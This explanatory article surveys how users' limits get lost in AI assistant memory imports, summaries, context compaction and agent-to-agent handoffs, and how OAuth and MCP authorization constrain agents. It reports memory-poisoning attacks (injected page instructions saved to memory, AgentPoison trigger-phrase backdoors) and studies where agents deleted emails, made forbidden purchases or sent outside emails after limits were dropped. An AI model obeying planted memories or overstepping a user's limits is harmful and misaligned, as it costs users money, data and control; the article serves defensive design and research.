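Article 20 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets a person obtain the personal data she has provided to a company and pass it to another. The company must supply the data in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format, and she can ask for a direct transfer where that is technically feasible. The right covers automated processing based on her consent or on a contract. But companies don't have to build compatible systems, and a new provider doesn't have to import the data.

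The traveller's own messages clearly count as data she provided. It is less clear whether a model's summary of her does. In guidelines revised in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities counted data observed from a person's use of a service as provided by that person, but not conclusions the company draws from it. On that reading, she can take the message about the stairs with her under Article 20, but probably not a note that she is "an anxious traveller" if the model inferred it. She can request such a note under the right of access in Article 15, which gives her a copy but no right to have it transferred.

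The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further for the companies it covers. Article 6(9) requires gatekeepers, the large platforms that the European Commission designates, to give users free and effective data portability, including continuous, real-time access. This covers data that users provide and data their activity generates, and users can authorize another company to receive it. The duty applies only to services named in a gatekeeper's designation, so an AI assistant isn't covered just because a large company owns it. An assistant might still qualify, because the law lists virtual assistants among the types of service it can cover.

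Neither law prescribes a format for AI memory or requires an export to record who may be told a fact. A company could comply fully with both laws and still export the information about the user's mobility condition without the restriction on who may be told about it.

### When memory keeps the claim but drops its limits

The same kind of loss occurs within a single assistant during consolidation, when it turns conversations into lasting memories. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to the source of a claim in this step. For example, company B's agent might report that the traveller accepts non-refundable fares. If assistant A stores this as the traveller's own decision, it may later buy such a fare without asking. The paper calls this "authority collapse".

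They distinguish three labels. An authorized memory comes from the user and can support an action on her behalf. An attested memory records what a trusted source reported, such as a calendar showing a free afternoon, but doesn't establish that she wants to book it. An unendorsed memory can serve as background but can't justify a protected action without her approval. If Π(ℓ) is the set of uses that the correct label ℓ permits, and Π̂(m) is the set of uses that the stored memory m implies, an error occurs when

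Π̂(m) ⊈ Π(ℓ).

In words, the memory appears to permit something that its source did not.

To test this, the researchers built 350 pairs of conversations from airline, retail and telecom tasks. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim and led to the same later task. In one, the user made the claim herself, and in the other it came only from a source that couldn't authorize the action, such as a third-party report or the assistant's own suggestion. The researchers tested seven sets of instructions for writing memories, five of them adapted from existing memory systems, on seven models each.

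Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. The remaining combination avoided it only because it dropped all 350 unauthorized claims. The figure of 48 exaggerates the problem, since a single error in 350 cases was enough to count a combination. Error rates in those 48 ranged from 2.6% to 44.3%, and the average over all 49 was 17.8%. Overall, the systems dropped 74.0% of the unauthorized claims, and about two-thirds of the claims they kept lost their limits.

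The systems also dropped 38.5% of the claims the user had made herself. This may be the more noticeable failure for someone who wants her preferences remembered.

When the instructions only required the models to keep each claim, 55.8% of the unauthorized claims ended up with too much authority. Adding an instruction to record who made each claim, how certain they were and whether the user had agreed reduced this to 9.9%.

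The researchers then gave seven models ready-made memories to act on, to see whether the loss mattered later:

| What the model received | Took the forbidden action | Completed the permitted task |
|---|---|---|
| Claim without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim with its source described in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim without its source, plus a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Claim with its source described, plus a correct authority label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

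Without the source, the models acted about equally often whether or not the user had authorized the action. Describing the source in words helped only a little, which is a bad sign for text-only imports. The labels worked much better, but how well they worked depended on the model. GPT-5.4 mini still took the forbidden action in 33.1% of cases when a claim that had lost its source was correctly labeled.

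In a complete system, where one model predicted the labels and the memory kept them, forbidden actions fell from 16.9% to zero, and the share of permitted tasks completed barely changed (39.7% and 40.0%). This is promising, but the test covered only one combination of models, and the researchers had chosen those models using some of the same 350 pairs. On the 70 pairs they had set aside, forbidden actions fell from 10 to zero, though the true rate could still be as high as about 4%.

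Imports complicate these labels because the benchmark treats what the user says as authorized, but her old assistant wrote the text she pastes in. If the new assistant labels all of it as hers, it will record any guesses by the old assistant as her statements. Under the researchers' rule, the label should follow the source that established the claim, not whoever repeated it last. The new assistant should therefore treat the imported text as the old assistant's report until she confirms it. *A Life of Its Own* describes a similar distinction in GAIA, an assistant whose instructions for extracting memories exclude its own claims as evidence about the user.

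Authority labels also don't control disclosure. The traveller stated her mobility condition herself, so "authorized" is the correct label, but it doesn't indicate that the assistant may share the condition only with the airline. That restriction needs a separate confidentiality label. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, finds a similar gap in CoALA, a widely cited design that separates types of memory but doesn't specify which of them may justify an action.

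### False and injected entries

A memory can also be false from the start because someone planted it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes an attack by Zou, Dong and colleagues in which a web agent read a manipulated product page and saved the injected instructions to its memory. The agent later recalled them on other websites, which let the attack get around permission checks. A prompt injection can therefore outlast the session in which the agent read it. The paper also describes AgentPoison, an attack in which someone with access to a shared store adds entries that the agent retrieves only when a request contains a certain phrase. The agent's accuracy on other requests doesn't suffer, so users have little reason to suspect anything.

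An import could carry a planted entry to the new assistant, since Anthropic's prompt tells the old assistant to omit nothing. The user can review the result, but an entry such as "prefers hotels from the Miradouro group" would look like any other preference. If her assistants used a shared store, the entry could reach the others without an import.

Recording the source helps only if an attacker can't forge the record. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which one planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The fix was to link each result to the tool call that produced it, rather than rely on the text's own description of its origin. Pasted text has no such link, so the words "the user confirmed this" don't prove that the user did.

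Entries can also become false without any attack. In another study they cite, memory stores that only added entries did worse than no memory after earlier facts changed to their opposite, while a system that revoked contradicted entries stayed accurate. If the traveller recovers from her condition, an imported list might contain both the old fact and the new one, perhaps without dates to show which is current.

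Repeatedly rewriting memories also adds errors. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that LLMs drop useful details and introduce false rules when they consolidate memories. In one test, GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 puzzles without memory, but its accuracy fell when it used memories it had repeatedly consolidated. Those memories were lessons about solving puzzles, so the result is only indirect evidence about personal preferences.

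### Remembered facts in the wrong setting

An assistant can share a memory with the wrong people even when the memory is accurate and its source is clear. Zhan and colleagues point to a separate benchmark for this problem, CIMemories by Mireshghallah and colleagues, which tests whether models use remembered information in appropriate contexts. An assistant could do well on authority and still fail this test, for example by telling a hotel about a condition the traveller did describe.

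An assistant can disclose a user's personal details just by searching the web. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use remembered details to improve a web search, such as a user's diet when she looks for a restaurant. In the Lisbon case, before any agent has contacted a hotel, a search for "step-free hotels near the conference centre" could reveal to the search service that the user needs step-free access.

The available settings can't prevent this selectively. ChatGPT users can start a temporary chat without memory or tell ChatGPT not to mention something again, and Claude users can turn memory off for one chat or exclude health topics from it altogether. These settings control what the assistant stores or uses, but they don't let the traveller choose who may receive a fact. If she turns memory off for the Lisbon booking, the assistant won't pass on her condition from memory to the hotel, but it also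 won't remember to tell the airline.

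## How limits are lost in summaries and handoffs

The traveller's limits can also weaken during a task, without any attacker, when one agent writes a message for another or replaces its own long history with a summary. In both cases, a model selects what to pass on. In experiments from 2026, models usually kept the goal but often dropped or softened the limits, much as stored memories can lose the source of a claim.

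### Mentioned but no longer binding

A blocker is an unresolved condition that must stop an action until someone resolves it. For example, company B's agent may not buy a non-refundable room until the traveller has approved it. Sun and colleagues built office tasks around such blockers and divided each task into three steps:

1. A reviewer reads the full record, including the rules, and identifies the blocker.
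2. A model writes the handoff.
3. An executor picks an action from a fixed list. It sees the goal and the handoff but not the full rules.

In one task, the user wants to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline, but the security approval is missing. The handoff still mentions the approval but describes it as a formality that should not hold up the deadline, which makes the limit read more like a preference. The executor acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

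The researchers therefore distinguish between information that is still available and information that still restricts what the next agent may do. They describe a blocker with four fields, z = (s, q, o, f):

| Field | In the Lisbon case |
|---|---|
| s, stop status | Do not buy this room |
| q, unresolved prerequisite | The traveller has not approved a non-refundable rate |
| o, responsible authority | The traveller, whom company B can reach through assistant A |
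| f, fallback | Offer a refundable room or ask her |

The reviewer had identified the blocker correctly in all 1,296 runs, so any loss happened afterwards. The researchers then varied how the handoff presented it:

| How the handoff presented the blocker | Blocker weakened or lost | Executor chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0% | 0% |
| In a summary that kept a fixed structure | 27.8% | 0% |
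| Beside a similar case from the past | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| As a change to an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| After repeated claims that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| As something for the next agent to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| In a summary of earlier summaries | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Repeated summarizing damaged the most handoffs, but leaving the approval decision to the next agent led to about twice as many forbidden actions. This is likely because the next agent can mistake being given the decision for permission, whereas a vague summary leaves it unsure.

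These figures show the effect of each kind of handoff but not how often agents write that kind, because the researchers set up each one on purpose. The tasks were synthetic, and a single model response simulated the whole series of summaries. The executor also worked under a rule that a caveat alone was no reason to stop, which makes forbidden actions more likely. The models differed widely. GPT-5.4 mini never chose a forbidden action, while one DeepSeek configuration chose one in 58.3% of its runs.

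Five other models checked 240 of the handoffs without knowing how the researchers had produced them. Their majority verdict matched the original scoring in 93% of cases on whether the blocker still restricted action, but in only 65% on whether the handoff named the person responsible. The main result is therefore more reliable than the figures on how often handoffs named that person.

### When an agent shortens its own history

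Before a long task fills an agent's context window, the harness usually has a model summarize the work so far, then removes the older messages and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. Company B's travel agent might do it after reading dozens of hotel pages, and neither the traveller nor assistant A would notice.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that the assistant OpenClaw had started deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. In a similar test, described in *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and added "don't act until I tell you to". The harness compacted the conversation once it passed 100,000 tokens (word fragments). The researchers then used a scripted message to tell the agent to continue, without authorizing any deletion.

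In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the next message, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. Keeping a limit in the agent's context helps but doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it.

For a broader test called ConPACT, the researchers inserted 15 different instructions into long chats, tool-use sessions and research tasks. On average, only 17% survived compaction. They also tested 126 instructions that programmers had written in real GitHub issues (requests to fix or change software). No compaction method kept more than 28.6% of those.

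Real sessions gave a much better result. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, took 44 recorded coding sessions between people and agents. They used a model to extract the 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and a model judge to check the next summary for each one. The summaries kept 81% of them. But the losses depended heavily on the kind of constraint:

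- 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe what to build;
- 35.9% of process instructions, which describe how to work;
- 36.8% of scope exclusions, which state what the agent must leave alone.

"Read the calendar, do not change it" contains a scope exclusion, which tells an agent what it must not do. Salle and colleagues suggest that models write summaries to continue the task. An agent can continue without knowing about the exclusion, so the summary may omit it. If a summary omits feature requirements, a coding agent can recover many of them by rereading its own files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

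Repeated compaction makes the loss worse. In another of their tests, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules, one of which was not to use the internet. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the instructions for summarizing explicitly asked for constraints. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a lost rule can't be recovered. But the lost rules don't explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

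### What agents do once a limit is gone

Losing a limit does harm only if it changes what the agent does. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested how often this happens by giving agents a rule, letting them work and then asking them to do something that would break it. The experiment covered nine tasks, seven models and 1,323 runs. One rule banned purchases over $100, and another banned emails to outside addresses.

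No agent broke a rule while it could see the full conversation. After one compaction, agents broke the rule in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% to 59% by model. Agents never broke the rule when the summary kept it, but did so in 38% of runs when the summary omitted it. Those two figures include runs in which Chen also simulated an attack, but a second check of 81 compacted runs by three model judges gave almost the same result (0% and 40%).

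Compaction mainly affected rules that a model has no reason to follow unless told to. Violations of these rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for prohibitions that models often observe anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. The traveller's 600-euro limit belongs to the first group, since no model would refuse a 640-euro trip without being told the limit.

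Chen also let one model write the summary and another act on it. An agent running on GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when it used its own summary and in 53% when it used DeepSeek's. A DeepSeek agent broke it in 93% of runs with its own summary and in 13% with GLM's. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the differences are large. So choosing a careful company B won't help the traveller much if assistant A has already dropped her limit.

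*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when limits are lost, not how often they are lost, because the researchers removed them on purpose. They ran five models through 1,800 simulated tasks, such as preparing a purchase from a vendor, and counted a violation only if an unauthorized action took effect. Every task could be completed using only permitted actions.

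When the limits were missing and a forbidden action was possible, agents took it in 55% of runs, compared with 9.3% when the limits were in place. In ten further kinds of task, the rate was 62% without the limits and 0% with them. Pressure such as a tight deadline had a smaller effect, raising violations from 49.3% to 60.7% when the limits were missing and a forbidden action was possible.

The researchers also compared summaries that kept the limits with summaries that omitted them. Agents violated the limits in 87% of runs when the summary omitted them and in none when it kept them. The 87% overstates the typical effect, because the researchers chose four kinds of task that had already produced many violations. The comparison still shows that shortening a conversation isn't harmful in itself if the summary keeps the limits.

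### Why the survival rates differ so much

| Test | Limits that survived |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: instructions inserted into long histories | 17% on average |
| Chen: company rules, tight word limit for the summary | 22% (18 of 81 runs) |
| Wang and colleagues: instructions from GitHub issues | 28.6% at most |
| Salle and colleagues: three programming rules, first summary | About 69% |
| Salle and colleagues: real coding sessions | 81% |

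The biggest difference is probably how closely the limits relate to the work. Wang and colleagues made their long chats by joining about 128 separate conversations on similar topics, then added an instruction that usually had little to do with them. A summarizer could easily mistake that instruction for a leftover from an earlier subject. In the real sessions, over a third of the constraints were feature requirements, which any useful summary has to include. The traveller's limits are therefore best compared with the 63% survival rate for scope exclusions, not the overall 81%.

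The lengths of the history and the summary also matter. In tool-use sessions, Wang and colleagues found that about 90% of instructions survived when the history was only 10,000 tokens long. Chen found that rules survived in 88% of cases when the summary could be up to 300 words long, but in only 23% when the limit was 15 words.

The methods also differ in quality. The average of 17% includes two that don't use a language model to summarize. One keeps only the last five turns, and both lost nearly every instruction placed at the start. Even among language models, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 of the three programming rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73.

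Users can make their instructions slightly more likely to survive. In the ConPACT tests, instructions survived more often when the user repeated them, called them important or gave them late in the conversation, but none of these made survival reliable.

Most of these rates depend on a model judging whether a summary still contains a limit. When Salle and colleagues used a judge from a different model family, the measured loss in real sessions rose from 19% to 24.5%. A difference of a few points between studies therefore means little, but differences in judging can't explain the gap between 17% and 81%.

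### Losses in delegated work

In the handoff study, the researchers chose how to distort each message. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence of losses that were not deliberate. In the benchmark, a model must build a working AI agent for a simulated business customer. In the paper's harness, one agent plans the work and delegates the programming to a second agent, which sees only the planner's written instructions.

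The planner had the name of the field where attached documents would arrive, `file_data`, but in one case it described the document text to the programmer only as "whatever is in the input". The programmer guessed other field names, so the finished agent never read the contract it was supposed to review.

The researchers found this kind of loss in 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), or 23% of the builds in which the field mattered. The two strongest models in the comparison, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, never lost the name, but GPT-OSS-120B lost it in 8 of 18 builds. The count is unusually reliable because searching for an exact name requires no model judge, but it covers a technical detail rather than a user's limit. The researchers say that the planner can also lose business rules and the customer's answers, but that this is harder to measure.

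Delegation can also add things the user never said. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent that searches the web with a pair in which a coordinating agent delegates questions to a searching agent. On facts newer than the models' training data, the single agent was right 75% of the time. The pair was right 66% of the time when the coordinator had to delegate and 64% when it could choose whether to.

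One cause was that coordinators filled gaps with guesses. When asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a novel from 2026, GPT-5 told the searching agent to look up a song with that title, and the agent correctly returned the song's year, 2015. Similarly, assistant A might describe the traveller as "on a business trip, flexible on price" because many conference guests are, and company B would have no reason to doubt it.

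Information also got lost on the way back. When a website refused access, the single agent still answered 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 52% to 54% for the pairs. The single agent could see the error and try another source, while the coordinator in each pair received only a final answer. Likewise, a hotel agent that can't open the cancellation terms might return only the price, and assistant A wouldn't know that the room may be non-refundable.

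Telling the searching agents to report such failures had mixed results. On questions about economic growth, it raised GPT-5's accuracy under compulsory delegation from 35% to 44%, still far below the single agent's 89%. It lowered GPT-OSS's accuracy from 73% to 64%.

In these tests, the coordinating and searching agents always used the same model, and none of the experiments on limits tested a handoff between two companies' products. Chen's exchange of summaries between models comes closest, but both models worked in the same test harness. Real companies don't share definitions or context, so the losses in handoffs between their products could well be larger.

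### Keeping the exact words

The most direct remedy is to exempt limits from summarizing, which Chen calls constraint pinning. The harness copies the user's limits to a separate list, inserts them word for word after every compaction, and checks that the shortened context still contains them. Pinning reduced violations from 30% to zero across all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. Agents with pinned rules completed 99% of permitted requests, compared with 90% for agents that had the rule in the full conversation, so pinning did not make them overcautious.

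A system that keeps a list of the user's lasting instructions first has to recognize which instructions belong on it. Wang and colleagues used a small model that reads only the user's messages and records any lasting instructions. It captured 90% to 95% of them. Adding its list to the summary raised compliance from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The test offered two answers, so guessing would have scored 50%.

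Pinning the user's messages works less well between companies, because the messages that company B treats as the user's come from assistant A. If assistant A has already changed the limit to "around 600 euros", company B will preserve the wrong wording. The first agent therefore has to pin the user's original wording, and every later message has to include it.

Some harnesses already protect the developer's standing instructions from compaction. In Chen's tests, compaction did not weaken rules placed there, but violations rose by 50 points when the same rules came from a user's message. Company B's developers write company B's standing instructions, so the traveller's limits will normally arrive in a less protected part of the context.

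A pinned limit can also become outdated. If the traveller raises her budget to 700 euros, the harness has to replace the old entry instead of adding a second one. Sun and colleagues point out that a good system must preserve a judgment while its reasons hold and revise it when they change, but their experiments kept all permissions fixed. A message that falsely claims to come from the system's operator can also override a pinned limit, because the limit is still only text.

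### Separate fields and a second check

Structured fields make limits harder to blur. Sun and colleagues restored the four fields in 64 handoffs, most of them damaged. Executors then recognized the blocker in 99.2% of runs, up from 6.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. The repair also replaced the recommended action with the safe fallback, which probably contributed to the result.

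In a separate test with newly written handoffs, adding only the stop status reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the missing prerequisite reduced it to 73.4%. For the immediate decision, "do not buy" therefore matters more than "the traveller has not approved this". Later agents can use the other fields to see who can lift the restriction and what they may do in the meantime.

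Summaries with a fixed structure still weakened 27.8% of the blockers, so fields alone don't solve the problem. Srivastava and colleagues plan to pass the exact specification as a file so that the planner doesn't have to paraphrase it. Assistant A could do the same with the traveller's limits.

A third option is to leave the handoff as it is and have the executor check its authority before acting. Instructing the executor to look for visible authorization reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. They fell to zero when the executor could also see the result of a permission lookup, but the researchers supplied that result themselves. Company B can look up the traveller's approval only if someone has recorded it in a place that company B can read and trust.

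### Why a safe result can hide a damaged handoff

The check before acting changed the executor's behaviour but not the handoff message. When forbidden actions had fallen to zero, the blocker was still weakened or missing in 95.3% of the handoffs. A test of the final action alone would pass all of these, and the next agent to receive the same message might not make the check.

Weakened or missing limits can also go unnoticed when the agent has no reason or chance to break them. In another comparison by Sun and colleagues, a light summary weakened 25% of the blockers without causing any forbidden actions. Ying and colleagues found no violations when the limits were missing but no forbidden action was possible.

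Suppose company B's agent has lost the rule about non-refundable bookings, but the first suitable room happens to be refundable, so the traveller has no reason to complain. A week later the hotel cancels, and company B forwards its notes, without the rule, to company C, which finds only non-refundable rooms and buys one. A developer who tests such a chain should therefore check the final booking and also compare each message with the user's original limits, which requires an audit record of the messages.

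### The Lisbon handoff, written badly and well

A bad handoff from assistant A to company B might read:

```text
Please book a flight and hotel in Lisbon for a conference,
9 to 11 March. Budget is around 600 euros. The traveller likes
aisle seats, avoids early flights and prefers to check
non-refundable bookings first, but fares are rising today, so
use your judgement. She has a mobility condition. Please keep
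this confidential.
```

The message mentions nearly everything company B might need, but it doesn't present the limits as binding. "Around" turns the maximum into an estimate, and it is no longer clear that the amount covers both the flight and the hotel. "Prefers to check" makes a required approval sound as optional as an aisle seat. The rising fares give company B a reason to skip the approval, and "use your judgement" leaves the decision to company B. The last two sentences break the limit on disclosure, even though they include a request that company B respect it.

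A better version separates the limits from the preferences and gives each limit the four fields:

```text
TASK
Book a flight and a hotel in Lisbon for a conference,
9 to 11 March 2027.

LIMITS SET BY THE USER
Copy these word for word into any further handoff.

1. "The whole trip may cost at most 600 euros."
   Stop: do not book anything that takes the total for flight,
   hotel and fees above 600 euros.
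   Needed to lift this: a higher maximum from the user.
   Who can lift it: only the user, through assistant A.
   Until then: return the cheapest options and wait.

2. "Ask me before anyone buys something non-refundable."
   Stop: do not buy a non-refundable ticket or room.
   Needed to lift this: approval of that specific purchase.
   Who can lift it: only the user, through assistant A.
   Until then: offer a refundable option or ask.

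PREFERENCES
These are open to trade-offs: aisle seat, no flight before 8:00.

STATUS
Spent so far: 0 euros. Approvals given: none.

RETURN
The full price, the cancellation terms, the airline's booking
reference, and anything you could not check.
```

Two of the traveller's four limits are missing on purpose. Company B doesn't need the rule against changing her calendar because it has no access to it. The rule against mentioning her mobility condition is missing because stating it would reveal the condition. Assistant A can use the booking reference to arrange help directly with the airline.

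Copying the limits word for word is still not enough for the next handoff. Once company B has booked a flight for 340 euros, it also has to update the status, or company C may take the 600 euros as the hotel budget:

```text
STATUS
Spent so far: 340 euros on the flight.
Left for the hotel, including fees: 260 euros.
Approvals given: none.
```

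## OAuth: lending an agent limited access

Even a carefully worded handoff depends on a model to obey it. With OAuth, the traveller can grant an agent read-only access to her calendar, and the calendar service enforces that limit itself. But OAuth is poorly suited to enforcing her budget, and it can't control what an agent does with information it has already read.

### Reading the calendar

Without OAuth, the traveller might have to give assistant A her calendar password, which would let it do anything she can do. With OAuth she keeps the password to herself. Four parties take part:

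- the traveller, whom the standard calls the resource owner;
- assistant A's harness, called the client;
- the authorization server, where she signs in and gives consent;
- the calendar service, called the resource server.

One company may run both servers. If the calendar service offers its tools through MCP, the exchange follows the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026):

1. Assistant A calls the calendar service without a token. The service refuses and indicates where to find its authorization server.
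2. Assistant A generates a random secret and opens the authorization server's page in the traveller's browser. The request contains assistant A's identifier, the scope `calendar:read`, the calendar service's address and a value computed from the secret.
3. The traveller signs in and sees a consent screen, such as "Allow assistant A to view your calendar?"
4. If she agrees, the authorization server sends her browser back to assistant A with an authorization code.
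5. Assistant A sends the code and the secret straight to the authorization server, which checks them and returns an access token.
6. Assistant A includes the token in each request, and the calendar service checks it before answering.

The code passes through the browser so that the access token doesn't have to. An attacker might intercept the code there, but can't exchange it for a token without the secret. This use of a secret is called PKCE.

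### What the access token contains

Some access tokens are random strings that a service looks up with the authorization server. Others are signed JSON documents that the service can check by itself. Decoded, assistant A's token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.calendar.example",
  "sub": "user-123",
  "client_id": "https://assistant-a.example/client.json",
  "aud": "https://calendar.example/mcp",
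  "scope": "calendar:read",
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796468400,
  "jti": "token-456"
}
```

The IETF's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* standardizes this format, and Duende Software's *Why a Standard JWT Access Token Matters* (2026) explains the fields with a similar example.

| Field | Content | Use at the calendar service |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | The authorization server | Must match the server that the service trusts |
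| `sub` (subject) | The traveller's account | Determines whose calendar to open |
| `client_id` (client) | Assistant A | Identifies the program that is asking |
| `aud` (audience) | The calendar service | Must match the service's own address |
| `scope` | Reading the calendar | Must cover the requested operation |
| `exp` (expiry) | 11:00 UTC on 5 December 2026 | Must still be in the future |

The remaining fields are the time of issue, an hour before the expiry, and a unique number for the token.

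The authorization server signs the token, so assistant A can't change `calendar:read` to `calendar:write` without invalidating the signature. If the assistant tries to delete an event, the service rejects the request.

But the token contains nothing about Lisbon, so Assistant A can use it to read the traveller's medical appointments as well as the conference dates. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a service can't distinguish one action from another if the scope permits both.

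### What each safeguard stops

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, including an attacker who finds one in a log file. Several safeguards limit the damage from a leaked token, and the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires or recommends most of them.

The audience field stops one service from using a token at another. Suppose a hotel tool receives a token from assistant A and tries it on the traveller's calendar. The field contains the hotel tool's address, so the calendar service must reject the token. MCP clients must send the intended service's address with every token request, even if the authorization server doesn't support audience restrictions. Without that support, sending the address doesn't help.

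Short lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a stolen access token. MCP recommends them but sets no maximum. But a booking can take days, and users don't want to approve access again every hour, so the authorization server can issue a refresh token, which the client exchanges for new access tokens. A stolen refresh token is more dangerous because it lasts longer. For apps that can't keep a permanent secret, such as those on a user's own device, the authorization server must replace the refresh token at each use, so an old copy stops working.

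Proof of possession makes a stolen access token useless by itself. In the version called DPoP, the client creates a pair of cryptographic keys, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. The client signs a proof for every request with its private key, which a thief who has only the token can't do. MCP's authorization rules use bearer tokens and don't list DPoP among their standards, so companies that want it have to arrange it separately.

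MCP also forbids a server to forward a token it has received. For example, a booking company's MCP server that needs data from an airline may not pass on assistant A's token. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that the airline's logs might show the wrong program as the source of the request, and that the request could bypass controls that depend on who is calling. A server that forwards tokens unchecked could also serve as a relay for someone with a stolen token. The booking company must instead get its own token from the airline's authorization server, for instance through token exchange, a standard way to trade one token for another.

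All these safeguards keep unauthorized programs from using a token. They don't help when an assistant makes a call it shouldn't, such as by following an injected instruction, because it uses its own valid token and, with DPoP, its own key.

### Finding the right authorization server

MCP recommends its OAuth rules only for connections over the web. A server that runs on the user's own computer should take its credentials from its local environment instead.

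An assistant that does follow the rules may encounter many unfamiliar authorization servers. When the calendar service refuses the first request, its reply can include the address of a document listing the authorization servers the service trusts. If the reply has no address, assistant A looks for the document at a standard location. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the agent therefore never has to guess where to ask for permission, and nobody can trick it into asking the wrong server.

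Next, assistant A downloads a description of the authorization server. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the issuer in that description to match the identifier that assistant A used to find it. If a description at `attacker.example` lists `honest.example` as the issuer, assistant A must not use it.

After the traveller consents, assistant A makes a second check to guard against a mix-up attack. In this attack, someone who controls one of the authorization servers that assistant A uses tries to trick assistant A into sending them a code from a legitimate server. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because assistant A would send the attacker its PKCE secret along with the code. The July 2026 rules require assistant A to record the expected issuer before it opens the browser and compare it with any issuer named in the reply. If the two differ, assistant A must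 not send the code anywhere.

Assistant A can't always make this check, because authorization servers are advised but not required to identify themselves in the reply. If a server has never announced that it does so, assistant A continues without the check. A later version of the Model Context Protocol is expected to make the identifying field mandatory.

### Identifying the assistant

The consent screen is only useful if the traveller can tell which program is requesting access. Many servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) let any program register itself and receive an identifier. According to the protocol, an administrator could end up with thousands of records for the same program. The July 2026 version deprecates this method in favour of identifying a program by a web address.

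In the token above, `https://assistant-a.example/client.json` is such an address. The document there contains the assistant's name and the return addresses to which an authorization server may send codes. The server downloads the document, checks that it contains the same identifier, and rejects any return address it doesn't list.

The document proves that company A controls the website, but it doesn't show which program on the traveller's computer receives the code. A malicious program on that computer could present company A's address as its own and wait for the code at a local address, and the traveller would see assistant A's name on the consent screen. The authorization server must therefore display the name of the computer or website that will receive the code, and it should show an extra warning if the code will go to a local address.

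Some assistants still hold credentials from the older registration method. They must store each credential under the name of the authorization server that issued it and must not present it to any other server. If assistant A uses such a credential and the calendar company changes its authorization server, assistant A has to register again. It would not have to with an identifier based on a web address, which works with both the old and new servers.

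Consent can also go to the wrong program when an MCP server stands between the assistant and another service. Suppose a booking company's server connects to an airline and uses one identifier there for all assistants. The attack then works as follows:

1. The traveller approves the connection, and the airline stores a cookie in her browser so that it doesn't have to ask again.
2. An attacker registers a program with the booking company's server and sends her a link.
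3. She opens the link, and the airline finds the cookie and skips its consent screen.
4. The booking company's server sends the attacker a code, which the attacker exchanges for a token.

This is another confused deputy, because the server treats the traveller's consent to one program as consent to another. To prevent this, MCP requires such a server to ask the traveller about each new client before contacting the airline.

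### Asking for more access later

An assistant should start with few scopes and request more when it needs them. When its token doesn't cover an operation, the service should reply with an `insufficient_scope` error and name the missing scope. In MCP's step-up authorization flow, the client then combines the new scope with those it requested before, sends the user back to the authorization server and retries the call.

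In the Lisbon case, the step-up procedure would prompt the traveller to grant exactly the access she has ruled out. If assistant A tries to add her flight to the calendar, the service returns an error stating that `calendar:write` is required, and a client acting for a user should normally attempt the step-up. She can refuse, but she might click "Allow" because she assumes the booking requires it. MCP lets clients handle the error in other appropriate ways, and assistant A's harness should do so here. To do that, it needs a record of her limit, which neither the token nor the error message contains.

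The first request can be too broad as well. If the service's initial refusal doesn't name a scope, the client should request every scope on the service's published list. The maintainers argue that a general-purpose client can't judge which scopes it needs, and that the authorization server and the user can decide. The list should contain only the minimum for basic functions, but the maintainers say that publishing every possible scope is a common mistake. If a calendar service did this, assistant A's first request would include permission to delete events.

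### What scopes can't express

A scope can express "read the calendar, do not change it" because that limit concerns only the type of operation. The traveller's other limits depend on the details of each call. As with the summary meant for Alice, a scope such as `mail:send` doesn't restrict the text or the recipient, and a general permission to pay doesn't limit the amount.

Sharma and colleagues describe this as the difference between an operator, such as "transfer", and an operation, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". Under OAuth, the bank can ask only whether the agent may make transfers. They think narrower scopes such as `transfer_up_to_500` don't solve the problem, because a service would need one for every combination of amount and recipient. Some amounts also aren't known yet when the user consents. If she asks an agent to transfer a quarter of her balance at one bank to another, the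 second bank can't define a scope for that sum in advance.

Even a scope called `pay_up_to_600` wouldn't limit the traveller's total spending to 600 euros. An agent could pay 340 euros for the flight and 300 for the hotel, and each payment would be within the scope.

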